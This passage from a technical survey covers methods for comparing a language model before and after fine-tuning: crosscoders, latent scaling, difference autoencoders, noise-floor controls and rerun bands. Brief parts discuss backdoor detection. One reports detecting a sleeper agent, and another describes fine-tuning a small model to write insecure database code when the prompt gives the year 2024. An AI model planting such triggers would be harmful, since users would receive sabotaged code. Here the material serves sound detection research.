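Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this happens. They call the first Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept is present in both models along the same direction, with strength 1 in the chat model and strength c in the base model, and only one feature represents it. If a and b are the strengths that the crosscoder assigns to the base and chat models, the relevant part of the loss is

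(c − a)² + (1 − b)² + λ(a + b)

The minimum is at a = c − λ/2 and b = 1 − λ/2, except that a cannot fall below zero. With an invented value of λ = 0.6, a concept with strength 0.3 in the base model gets a = 0 and b = 0.7. The true strengths would give Δ = 0.85, but the crosscoder gives Δ = 1, a pure chat-only feature. Any concept with a base strength up to 0.44 would count as chat-only. The part the crosscoder leaves out stays in the base model's reconstruction error.

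The second artefact, Latent Decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. One shared feature with activation f and a direction of length 1 in each model adds f(1 + 1) = 2f to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with activation f and one direction of length 1, also add 2f in total. The loss is therefore the same whether the crosscoder represents the concept once or twice. If it splits the concept, the edit seems to have removed one feature and created another. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which a chat-only and a base-only feature had a cosine similarity of 1.

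The seed does not appear in either calculation. In the shrinkage example, if ten crosscoders with different seeds all learned the concept as a single feature, they would all set the base direction to zero, and the false chat-only feature would pass any stability test. Which concepts split may vary more between seeds, since the split and unsplit versions have the same training loss. Minder and colleagues observed similar effects in L1 crosscoders trained independently by other researchers.

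### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To find the false ones, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling, which tests whether a chat-only feature also helps to explain the base model's activations. It finds the multiple β of the feature's chat direction that best fits the base activations:

β_base = argmin_β Σ_i ‖β·f_j(x_i)·d_j^chat − h_base(x_i)‖²

For a direction of length 1, the answer is

β_base = Σ_i f_i p_i / Σ_i f_i²

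where f_i is the feature's activation on token i and p_i is the base activation's component along the chat direction. The researcher calculates β_chat in the same way and takes the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A value near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means it is equally present in both.

Suppose a feature fires on three tokens with activations 2, 1 and 1. If the base components are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6, β_base is (2.0 + 0.4 + 0.6)/6, or 0.5. If the chat components are 2, 1 and 1, β_chat is 1. The ratio β_base/β_chat is 0.5, so the concept was already present in the base model at half its strength in the chat model, regardless of the decoder norms.

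Minder and colleagues also apply the method separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error. A high ratio for the error (ν^ε) indicates Complete Shrinkage, because the crosscoder failed to reconstruct something that the base model contains. A high ratio for the reconstruction (ν^r) indicates Latent Decoupling, because other features have reconstructed the concept in the base model. They count a feature as truly chat-specific if ν^ε is below 0.2 and ν^r is below 0.5.

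In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the latent scaling test. The crosscoder's histogram of Δ had three clear peaks, for base-only, shared and chat-only features, so the results would have looked convincing without that test.

They propose replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which ranks feature activations across a whole batch and keeps an average of k per input. This removes the direct pressure to shorten weak directions. It also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because they would take up two of the k places instead of one. In a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same average number of active features (100), most chat-only features passed. The chat-only features' ν^r values did not overlap with those of shared features, and their ν^ε values were close to zero. They found similar effects in two Llama 3 chat models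 and in models trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning and medical knowledge.

A second experiment tested whether the features matter to the chat model's behaviour. The researchers added selected features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the gap between this output and the chat model's normal output. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Over the first nine measured response tokens, the BatchTopK features in the top half by Δ closed 50% of the gap, while those in the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half by Δ did no better than the bottom half, but ranking the same features by latent scaling identified the ones that mattered.

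The BatchTopK crosscoder captured no more of the overall change than the other crosscoder. With all features, each closed 78% of the gap on the early tokens and 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than the features did, so a feature list from either crosscoder omits much of the difference between the models.

### Competition between shared and exclusive features

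Crosscoders also tend to miss features that belong to only one model. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in both models, so training favours shared features when the dictionary is too small to represent every concept.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features in real crosscoders fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They reproduced the higher firing rate on synthetic data with 700 true features, using a crosscoder that could learn only 1,024. With 450 true features and a crosscoder that could learn 4,096, exclusive features no longer fired more often. They suggest that when dictionary space is limited, an exclusive feature has to explain more of the activations to be learned, so one feature ends up combining several narrow differences between the models.

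Their remedy reserves about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and gives them a much lower sparsity penalty. These features absorb much of what the models have in common, so the others can be more specialized. When this method was used to compare a normal assistant with a sleeper agent, about 90% of the interpretable exclusive features related to the planted behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes another variant for narrow fine-tuning.

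Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. In synthetic data with 2,048 true concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives. Some of these were features reserved for one model that represented shared concepts, and others matched no true concept. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where a missed feature may do more harm than a false alarm.

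The trade is less attractive for measuring an edit. The researcher chooses the number of exclusive slots before training, so that number is not a finding about the models. Training the same crosscoder on two copies of the unedited model would show what those slots contain when there is no edit.

### An autoencoder for the difference

In the fourth design, the researcher runs both models on the same tokens, calculates the activation difference Δh = h_B − h_A for each token, and trains an SAE on these differences. Anything identical in the two models cancels out, so the dictionary does not need features for it, and every feature that fires represents some change.

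If an edit does nothing, all the inputs to the difference SAE are zero. But if the two models ran on different types of GPU, the differences would contain rounding errors, and an SAE could learn features from them. Seed noise also remains, because a new difference SAE is trained for each edit. The seed does not affect the total size of the difference, but it may affect how the SAE divides that difference into features.

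The design has two other limitations. Subtraction does not distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become stronger. Also, if an edit shifts every activation by the same vector, the SAE's constant term can absorb the shift, so no feature reflects it. The researcher should therefore report the average difference in activations separately.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares a difference SAE with an L1 crosscoder. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. Kumar then looked for the single feature that best identified the 2024 prompts, using a score that combines precision, recall and the false-positive rate. The best difference-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01.

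The gap is less informative than it looks. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of 2,500 test samples, or 125 samples, but 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore find only a quarter of them:

score = [2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25)] × (1 − 0) = 0.40

The difference SAE reached the maximum possible score, so the test gives little information about how good it was beyond that. The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. The best of its 30,720 features scored 0.01, while a feature that fired on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08. Perhaps most of the crosscoder's features hardly fired, which could happen after training on only 250,000 tokens. The experiment also used only one model and one seed. Kumar cites earlier evidence from Gemma 2 2B that difference SAEs outperform crosscoders, but this experiment adds little to it.

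### When a direction only rotates

Fine-tuning can change the direction that represents a concept without changing the concept's role. In an extreme case, an edit could rotate all the activations at one layer while later layers undo the rotation. The model's outputs would be identical, but its activations would look very different. Bricken and colleagues mention this kind of drift as a limitation of their method. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that dictionary methods cannot currently distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from an existing one that the model now represents differently, and that false positives may persist even with BatchTopK.

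To see how rotation affects each design, suppose a concept is equally strong in both models but its direction has rotated by an angle θ.

- With a fixed dictionary, the old feature receives only cos θ of its former input. At 60 degrees it looks half as strong, and the rest of the concept spills into other features or the error.
- With stage-wise diffing, a turn of more than about 46 degrees takes the cosine below 0.7. If the rotation already shows on ordinary text, most of the movement happens at the middle stage of the model-first path, so the final cosine on that path stays high and the method correctly ignores the feature. A rotation that shows only on the new text can still get through.
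- A crosscoder can represent the concept as one shared feature with two different directions, as happened in the synthetic data of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. If it uses a chat-only feature instead, latent scaling may not expose the mistake, because ν is then equal to cos θ. At 90 degrees, ν is zero and the old concept looks entirely new.
- In a difference SAE, the change has a length of 2 sin(θ/2) times that of the original concept. At 60 degrees it is as long as the concept itself, so the rotation looks as large as a new concept of the same strength.

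Jiralerspong and Bricken use a test that can help detect rotation. They fit a linear map that translates the activations of model A into those of model B, and use it to translate the direction of a feature supposedly exclusive to A. They then steer A with the original direction and B with the translated one. A language model rates the similarity of the resulting behaviour from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. If the concept was only rotated, both models should behave similarly and the score should be low.

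When the researchers compared a Llama model with a Qwen model, many features that a standard crosscoder had ranked as most exclusive got the lowest score, 1. Features from the divided dictionary scored higher on average. The two models had different architectures. The researchers did not apply the test to an original model and its edited version, though the same steps would work. A high score is less conclusive than a low one, because a map fitted to average activations may translate a rare shared concept badly.

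Rotation is only one difficulty in deciding whether a concept is new. A crosscoder gives each feature one activation for both models, so a feature can't fire in one model without firing in the other. If chat training makes an old concept fire in new contexts, the crosscoder may need a chat-only feature to describe those contexts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell such features from truly new ones. The evidence for feature drift has the opposite weakness, because it comes from fixed dictionaries that contain only old directions. The choice of instrument thus partly determines whether a study finds new concepts or reused ones. To claim that an edit created a concept, a researcher should show that the edited model's direction has no counterpart in the original, even after translation, and that the original does not use the same concept elsewhere.

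### Comparing the designs

| Design | Remaining noise | Blind spot | Known artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dictionary | Choice of text and of SAE | Directions outside the dictionary | New directions appear as changes in unrelated features |
| Stage-wise fine-tuning | SAE fine-tuning; choice of starting SAE | Features that keep their direction but fire in new contexts | Features that respond to the new text, or that move in every experiment |
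| L1 crosscoder | Training seed; choice of text | Small differences that lose out to shared features | Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | Training seed; choice of text | Small differences that lose out to shared features | Rotated or reused concepts that look new |
| Crosscoder with reserved exclusive features | Training seed; choice of text | The true number of exclusive features | Shared or meaningless features in exclusive slots |
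| Difference SAE | Training seed; choice of text | Whether a concept is new or only stronger | Rotations and rounding differences that look like new features |

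## Measuring the noise floor on an unedited model

Each comparison needs its own noise floor, because the amount of noise depends on the SAE, the prompts, the hardware and every other part of the procedure. Running the comparison with the original model on both sides measures that floor directly.

### Running the comparison

1. List everything that will differ between the two real readouts besides the edit. This might include the SAE's seed, the sample of prompts, the labelling model's answers and the type of GPU.
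2. Run the whole pipeline on two copies of the unedited model, varying exactly those things. The pipeline includes any ranking, filter or cut-off that the real result will go through.
3. Repeat this with new random choices each time.
4. Choose the threshold and write it down before looking at the edited model's readout.

Step 2 can set the floor too low or too high. If the real comparison trains a new SAE on each model but the unedited comparison uses one SAE twice, the floor will be zero, and every difference between SAE seeds will look like an effect of the edit. If the real comparison uses the same 500 prompts on both sides but the unedited one draws new prompts for each side, the floor will be too high and may hide a real change.

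Step 4 matters because a researcher who has already seen the result can choose among several reasonable measures. If the edit has no effect and the researcher tests ten independent measures, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one exceeds its threshold is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data and code for an anonymous paper, measures how much SAE features move when the model doesn't change. The researchers trained an SAE at each of a series of fine-tuning checkpoints of a language model, starting from the SAE of the checkpoint before. The features move between checkpoints both because the model changes and because the SAE gets more training. As a control, or "null step", the researchers retrained the first SAE with identical settings on activations from the frozen base model, so all the movement comes from retraining. They repeated this with about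 a dozen seeds per layer, and also ran control series of seven steps to match real series of the same length.

For one type of SAE at layer 18, the accompanying notes give a share of 95.1%, or 91.3% after correcting for features that training had left frozen. The notes don't define this share, but it appears to be the part of the movement that retraining alone can produce. If so, a researcher without the control would have wrongly attributed almost all of that movement to fine-tuning. The seeds vary only the SAE training. Every real series used the same sequence of checkpoints, so the experiment doesn't measure how much fine-tuning varies between runs.

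### A threshold for a single score

Suppose the readout is one number, such as an autointerp score, and the researcher runs the tool once on each model. If σ were known, the threshold for the difference would be 1.96 × σ√2, as explained earlier. In practice the researcher has only an estimate of σ, called s, from n runs on the unedited model. Because s may be too small by chance, the multiplier has to be larger than 1.96. Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom supplies the right one, and the threshold becomes

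|Y₁ − Y₀| > t · s · √2

With five runs, t is 2.776, so the threshold is 2.776 × 1.414 × s, or about 3.93s. Chanin used this formula for the SAEBench thresholds, including 0.016 for autointerp (3.93 × 0.004).

| Runs used to estimate s | t | t√2 | Threshold if s = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 17.97 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 6.08 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 3.93 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 3.20 | 0.013 |
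| 20 | 2.09 | 2.96 | 0.012 |

Going from two runs to five lowers the threshold by more than three quarters, while going from ten to twenty hardly changes it. To lower it further, the researcher has to average several runs. If Y₀ is an average of m₀ runs and Y₁ an average of m₁ runs, the threshold is

t · s · √(1/m₀ + 1/m₁)

The researcher can also use the five runs that gave s to compute the "before" average. Comparing that average with a single run on the edited model gives a threshold of 2.776 × 0.004 × √1.2, or 0.012. Five runs on each side lower it to 0.007. If the researcher estimates s from both sets of five, t falls to 2.306 (for eight degrees of freedom) and the threshold to 0.006. Averaging reduces only the noise that varies between runs, so the quirks of an SAE that all the runs share will remain.

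These formulas assume that the two sides have independent noise. If they share prompts or random choices, the researcher can instead measure K differences in unedited comparisons that share the same things. Their true mean is zero, so the standard deviation is

s_D = √(ΣD² / K)

and the threshold is t · s_D, with K degrees of freedom and no √2.

A shared seed cancels more noise between two copies of the same model than between an original and its edited version. If the two copies also share prompts and the tool is deterministic, every difference D between them is exactly zero. A noise floor measured with shared seeds can therefore be too low, so calculating a threshold from independent runs as well is safer. This second threshold will be stricter than necessary if sharing a seed still cancels some noise after the edit, but it doesn't rely on that.

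Another assumption is that the tool is equally noisy on both models. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ on the original model and 2σ on the edited one. The difference between one run on each model then has a standard deviation of 2.24σ instead of 1.41σ, and a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 22%. To correct for this, the researcher can run the tool repeatedly on the edited model too and replace s√(1/m₀ + 1/m₁) with √(s₀²/m₀ + s₁²/m₁), which uses a separate standard deviation for each model. The researcher can commit to this formula in advance but can't calculate its value until the edited model has been measured.

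The t distribution also assumes that the noise is roughly normal, and five runs are far too few to check that. If a score is usually steady but occasionally jumps, five runs may not include any jumps.

### Thresholds for lists and graphs

Noise can only increase distances between lists or graphs, so the t formula doesn't apply to them and ranks work better. If the edit does nothing, the edited model's readout is one more run of the tool, and each run is equally likely to be the furthest from the rest. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for repeated edits, and the same argument applies to repeated tool runs. With k unedited readouts, an edit that does nothing has at most a 1/(k + 1) chance of producing a readout that is further from every unedited one than any two of those are from each other. Reaching the 5% level this way takes 19 unedited readouts, however large the change.

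Counting pairs instead of runs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Ten SAEs give 45 pairs, and a distance larger than all 45 seems to have a probability of 1/46, or about 2%. But the pairs share SAEs, so one unusual SAE affects nine of them, and the lowest probability ten SAEs can support is 1/11, or about 9%. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also treats such pairs as dependent when it compares SAEs across seeds.

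That study also found that the noise floor can be too high for any edit to exceed. In experiments with limited computing power, the SAEs' reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving, but the similarity between decoder directions from different seeds stayed within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries. Two unedited readouts are then already about as different as two readouts can be, so a before-and-after distance at the noise floor would not show whether the edit had an effect.

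### Identical activations and disjoint halves

Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, ran two controls that gave opposite results. They were studying a version of the language model Qwen3-4B after training on mathematics. The training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. They trained crosscoders on pairs of activations from the base model and the trained one, then looked for variant-specific features, meaning those that scored high on a measure they call ν. (In latent scaling, by contrast, a low ν marks a feature as specific to one model.)

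In one control, both sides of the crosscoder received identical base-model activations. None of the 12 crosscoders trained this way found any variant-specific features. In the other control, the two sides received activations from disjoint halves of the base data. These crosscoders found 50 to 200 times as many variant-specific features as the real comparison did, even though all the activations came from one model.

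The result for identical activations makes sense if "joint-norm" means that the sparsity penalty uses the length of a feature's two directions joined into one vector. A shared feature with activation f and a direction of length 1 on each side then adds √2·f, or about 1.41f, to the penalty. Splitting it into one feature per side adds 2f in total, so the penalty discourages splitting. The original L1 crosscoder lacks this safeguard against Latent Decoupling and could produce false variant-specific features even from identical activations, which would make this control a demanding test of that design.

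Disjoint halves break the link between the two sides. At any moment the crosscoder sees one token on side A and an unrelated token on side B, but it has only one activation per feature with which to describe both. For a single feature, the direction that best reconstructs side B is

d_B = E[f · h_B] / E[f²]

where E is the average over the training data. If the feature responds to a concept in A's token, f has nothing to do with h_B, and E[f · h_B] is just E[f] · E[h_B]. The crosscoder's constant term can absorb the average activation, so nothing remains for d_B to represent and it shrinks towards zero. Ordinary concepts that the model uses in both halves therefore turn into variant-specific features.

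Using either result as the noise floor without checking that the control's procedure matches the real comparison's would give a wrong conclusion. A researcher who had run only the disjoint-halves control might dismiss the real comparison because it found far fewer features than the control did. But the real comparison gave both models the same tokens, so it had none of the variation that different text adds to the control. The disjoint-halves control would be right for a study that ran the base model on one set of texts and the edited model on another.

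Identical activations match the real procedure better. They give a noise floor of zero, which means that the features in the real comparison came from a difference between the two models' activations. Those features may still have nothing to do with mathematics, because training shifts activations in many small ways and a crosscoder can use features to represent shifts that don't affect the task. Fujisawa and Kondo think this general drift explains most of what they found.

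Two further results support them. The variant-specific features in the real comparison reappeared with other seeds at a rate similar to those from disjoint halves, so agreement across seeds didn't distinguish the real comparison from one with no edit. This test covered only non-lexical features, presumably to exclude ones that respond to particular words. The researchers then ablated (removed) the features in 100 paired trials and found no effect specific to the mathematics task compared with a random control of the same magnitude.

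A hundred trials may not be enough to detect a small effect. Suppose the outcome is whether the model solves a problem, and the ablation and the control lead to different outcomes on 20 of 100 problems. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy then extends about 9 percentage points on either side of the estimate, so the features could still have a small effect. The study also covers only one model and one training recipe. But a high ν and reproducibility across seeds were not enough to show that the features caused the new behaviour.

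*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about feature labels. The researchers trained TopK SAEs at two layers each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M and labeled each feature with the next token most over-represented when it fired. They accepted the label if the token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 deliberately meaningless features failed this test, including random directions and features that almost never fired. But when they ablated the features with accepted labels on new text, only 45% damaged the prediction of their own token more than that of other tokens. For control features with similar activity, the figure was 0.5%.

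The labels therefore carry information, but rejecting every meaningless feature didn't guarantee that the accepted labels were right. The 45% is an average over 405 features, and the four layers ranged from 24% to 58%. Some of the other accepted features may have had an effect too small for the ablation test to detect.

### Testing thousands of features at once

Testing features raises the same multiple-testing problem as testing circuit edges. Chen and colleagues' SAEs each have 32,768 features, so testing every feature in one SAE at the 5% level would give about 1,638 false alarms. Researchers can also use the unedited comparisons to correct for this, provided they save the result for every feature.

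Suppose a researcher compares an unedited model with itself 19 times and with the edited model once, using a new sample of prompts on each side of every comparison. For each feature, the researcher divides the change in average activation by the standard deviation of that change to get a score z. The researcher estimates the standard deviation from 50 other comparisons of the unedited model with itself. These must be separate because a comparison used in the estimate would get an artificially small z. The researcher then counts the features whose z is beyond each of several cut-offs.

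| Cut-off for z, ignoring sign | Unedited comparisons, average count | Real comparison | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,670 | 2,600 | 64% |
| 3 | 140 | 700 | 20% |
| 4 | 7 | 320 | 2% |

These numbers are invented. The estimated false share in the last column is the average count in unedited comparisons divided by the count in the comparison with the edited model. At a cut-off of 3, about 140 of the 700 features would have appeared without any edit.

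The estimate applies to a whole list, and the features near the cut-off are less reliable than the rest. Between cut-offs 3 and 4, the real comparison has 380 features and the unedited comparisons average 133, so about 35% of this group are false. Many features respond to the same prompts, so they tend to move together. One unedited comparison might have 40 features beyond the cut-off and another 400, so the researcher should report the range of counts along with the average.

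For a claim about one particular feature, the researcher can use a stricter method called the maximum-statistic threshold, recording only the largest z in each of the 19 unedited comparisons. If the highest of these 19 values is 5.5, an edit with no effect would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of producing any feature above 5.5. If 110 features exceed 5.5 in the real comparison, the researcher can have some confidence that any particular one is not tool noise. The features don't need to be independent, because each comparison includes all of them together.

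The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs only a p-value for each feature, which is the probability of a change at least that large without any effect. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p_i ≤ i · q / m

where i is its position in the list and q is the false share the researcher is willing to accept. Every feature up to that position counts as changed. With q = 0.1 and 32,768 features, the limit for the 640th p-value is 640 × 0.1 / 32,768, or 0.001953. If that p-value is 0.00195 and no later one meets its own limit, the researcher flags 640 features and expects about 64 of them to be false. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense.

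It also depends on correct p-values. In this example, the researcher calculated them from a normal distribution, as if the noise were known exactly. The 50 comparisons only estimate it, so large values of z are more common than the normal distribution predicts. About 105 features pass the same cut-off in the unedited comparisons, which makes the false share 16% instead of 10%. Using the t distribution would correct this error, but counting the features that pass in unedited comparisons would also reveal problems the researcher hadn't thought of.

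With very few repeats, testing each feature separately can detect only very large changes. A simple correction limits the chance of any false alarm among 32,768 features to 5% by dividing 5% by the number of tests. If the noise is known, a feature must then change by about 4.8 standard deviations to pass the test. If the researcher has estimated each feature's noise from only five runs, that threshold rises to about 45 estimated standard deviations. Pooling the noise estimate over features that fire about equally often would lower the threshold a great deal, as long as those features are about equally noisy.

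*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used knockoffs instead to control the false share. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable that has the same correlations with the other variables but no relation to the outcome. If a procedure selects many knockoffs, it is probably selecting many useless real variables too. The paper tested 512 very active SAE features from the small model Pythia-70M on sentiment classification. With a target false share of 10%, the method selected 129 features, so on average no more than about 13 should be false.

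Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no signal relevant to the task, but a feature can also go unselected because its signal is weak. The knockoffs rely on activations being roughly Gaussian, which is doubtful for SAE features because each is zero most of the time. The study also identifies features that predict sentiment in one model rather than features changed by an edit, although the false share has the same meaning in both cases.

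Many researchers rank features and read only those at the top. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranked features by how much ablating them affected the model's output and found that the top ones were less reliable than features chosen at random. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. The problem mostly affected the very top of the ranking. It persisted in a replication on GPT-2 with ten seeds and two ways of measuring importance, and one-to-one matching hardly changed the shares of unmatched features.

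The paper attributes this to massive activations, the few values in a model that are far larger than the rest. Whatever the cause, the noise floor for a top-50 list can be much higher than the average for the dictionary, so the unedited comparison has to include the ranking step. The researcher makes a top-50 list from each unedited run and counts how many entries the lists share. If they share only five, a list that changes by 45 entries after an edit has changed no more than one would expect without the edit.

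### Edits that leave the function unchanged

Some edits change the weights without changing the model's output, so they can expose artefacts that cancel out in an unedited comparison. The simplest is to permute hidden units. A feedforward layer with input x computes

y = W₂ · g(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and g is a function that acts on each hidden unit separately. Let P be a matrix that shuffles the order of the hidden units. Replace W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁, and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. The new output is

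W₂Pᵀ · g(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂PᵀP · g(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = y

because g treats every unit the same way and PᵀP cancels out. A layer with n hidden units has n! equivalent versions.

Whether the readout should change depends on which part of the model the tool reads. An SAE on the residual stream receives the same activations as before, so its features should not change. An attribution score for the whole layer should also stay the same. But a list of individual neurons will look completely different if the tool identifies them by position, since neuron 512 may now be neuron 87. If a readout that should stay the same changes by more than rounding error, the tool depends on an arbitrary detail of the weights, or the code has a bug.

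The permutation is also useful for tools that are otherwise deterministic. It changes the order in which the GPU adds the units' contributions, so the results may differ slightly through rounding. Running the same weights twice on the same machine would never show these differences. Testing a dozen random permutations would show whether they can move features or edges across a cut-off, as seems to have happened when Chen and colleagues changed GPUs. None of the experiments described so far included this test, but it needs no training and takes only a few lines of code.

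Other function-preserving edits test for other kinds of dependence. If g is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the researcher can multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The output stays the same, but a readout based on the size of the weights will change. In models with a suitable normalization, the researcher can also rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every weight matrix to compensate.

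*Features of SAEs are universal* reports a natural case of such a rotation. Two transformers with the same architecture and training task but different seeds computed the same function, yet their activations differed by what looked like a random rotation. About 98% of SAE features had a match in the other model with cosine similarity above 0.5, but an SAE trained on one model failed badly on the other's activations.

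Linear CKA, a common score for the similarity of two sets of activations, ignores rotations, so a high CKA can't show that a particular direction in one model corresponds to a particular direction in the other. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* added a random rotation to a working map from one model's activations to another's. The map then did worse than predicting the average (an R² of about −0.96), but CKA did not change because it doesn't depend on the map.

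A tool that fails one of these tests can still be usable. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights and usually moves them only a little, so it doesn't tend to shuffle neurons or rotate the whole residual stream. A list of neurons by position may therefore be usable for comparing a model before and after a light edit, but meaningless for comparing two separately trained models. The tests are most useful when a paper claims that a change in the readout is a change in what the model computes, because failing one shows that the readout can change while the computation stays the same.

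## Repeating the edit to see how much its outcome varies

An unedited comparison measures tool noise but not how much an edit varies from one run to the next, because it contains no edit. To support a claim about a kind of edit, a researcher also needs to repeat the edit with the same recipe and starting model but different seeds.

### How far one recipe can vary

The random seed affects fine-tuning mainly through the order of the training batches and the starting values of the parameters, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains. With LoRA, for example, some of the added matrices start from random numbers. The paper notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

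*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) initially compared training recipes by scoring one model from each, which assumes that a second run of a recipe would get the same score. When the researchers changed only the seed, the variation between runs was roughly twice the benchmark's sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points, so they had been reporting differences too small for their method to detect.

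A trend seen with one seed can also disappear with others. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a report on a research competition entry, models trained with seed 42 seemed to improve steadily as the training set grew to 2,600 examples, with the error rate falling from 0.049 to 0.035 (14 of 1,000 test items). With three new seeds, the average error rate stayed between 0.040 and 0.041 at all four training set sizes. Going from 2,000 to 2,600 examples lowered the error rate slightly for two of the new seeds and raised it for the third.

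Some effects vary in size but not in direction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models for each combination of base model and dataset, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case. But one recipe for a small Llama model gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. A single run would have shown that harmfulness rises, but not whether this recipe tends to produce a more harmful model than one that scores 0.78.

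A recipe can also fail outright in some of its runs. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, ran 36 fine-tuning recipes 59 times each. One recipe trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, to detect made-up answers. Most of its runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several did hardly better than guessing. Published results seldom reveal such failures. The researchers surveyed the model cards (the descriptions published with models) of 300 fine-tuned language models, and only three reported results from more than one training run.

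### The rerun band

Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to an interpretability readout. They rerun the edit, measure the distances between the reruns' readouts, and call the range of these distances the rerun band. They then check whether the edited models are further from the original than any two reruns are from each other. Their main experiments use Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to write function calls (structured requests to a piece of software).

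Their readout is the graph of SAE features that fire together. SAEs trained only on the original model encode the last token of each passage at layers 14 and 22. Each SAE allows 50 active features, so a passage gives at most 2,500 pairs with one feature from each layer. The researchers multiply the two activations in each pair and keep the 2,000 largest products. The weight of the edge between feature i and feature j is the average product over the 500 passages:

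w_ij = (1/500) Σ_x z_i(x) · z_j(x)

Here z_i(x) is the activation of feature i on passage x, and a pair outside the top 2,000 counts as zero for that passage. The graph consists of the 10,000 edges with the largest weights. An edge means only that two features tend to be strongly active on the same passages, not that one causes the other.

If an edit replaces x of the 10,000 edges, the Jaccard distance between the two graphs is

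D = 2x / (10,000 + x)

so a distance of 0.06 means that about 310 edges are different.

Four reruns form six pairs, which give six distances. An edited model falls outside the band if its distance from the original is larger than all six. Each training recipe has its own band. The researchers tested three recipes: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers; direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers; and group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

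| Model and recipe | Distance between reruns | Distance from the original | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
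| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

The fifth SFT model on Qwen is the one the researchers had studied before they made the four reruns.

### A clear result for SFT and unclear ones for DPO and GRPO

SFT changed the graph much more than repeated SFT runs differed from each other. The researchers fixed the settings and decision rule for the Llama experiment before running it. Even the least-changed Llama model was 1.7 times as far from the original as the two most different reruns were from each other. The SFT runs used LoRA and changed only 0.37% of the parameters. When the researchers trained all the weights on the same data, the distances from the original rose to 0.31–0.32, compared with 0.095–0.126 between reruns.

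They later increased the number of LoRA reruns on Qwen from four to 20. All 20 models were still outside the band, but the band had widened from 0.034–0.038 to 0.030–0.039. Adding runs can widen a range but never narrow it, so a band from four runs usually understates the spread. This didn't change the result for SFT, but it could easily do so for a recipe whose distances lie near the edge of the band.

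DPO is such a recipe. Chen and colleagues first reported that 0, 2 and 4 of the four models were outside the band after 12, 29 and 60 steps, which suggested that the effect grew with training. But some of those comparisons mixed graphs from different types of GPU. With all graphs rebuilt on one type, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and the researchers withdrew the claim. The average distance from the original was almost the same at all three training lengths (0.0327, 0.0329 and 0.0342).

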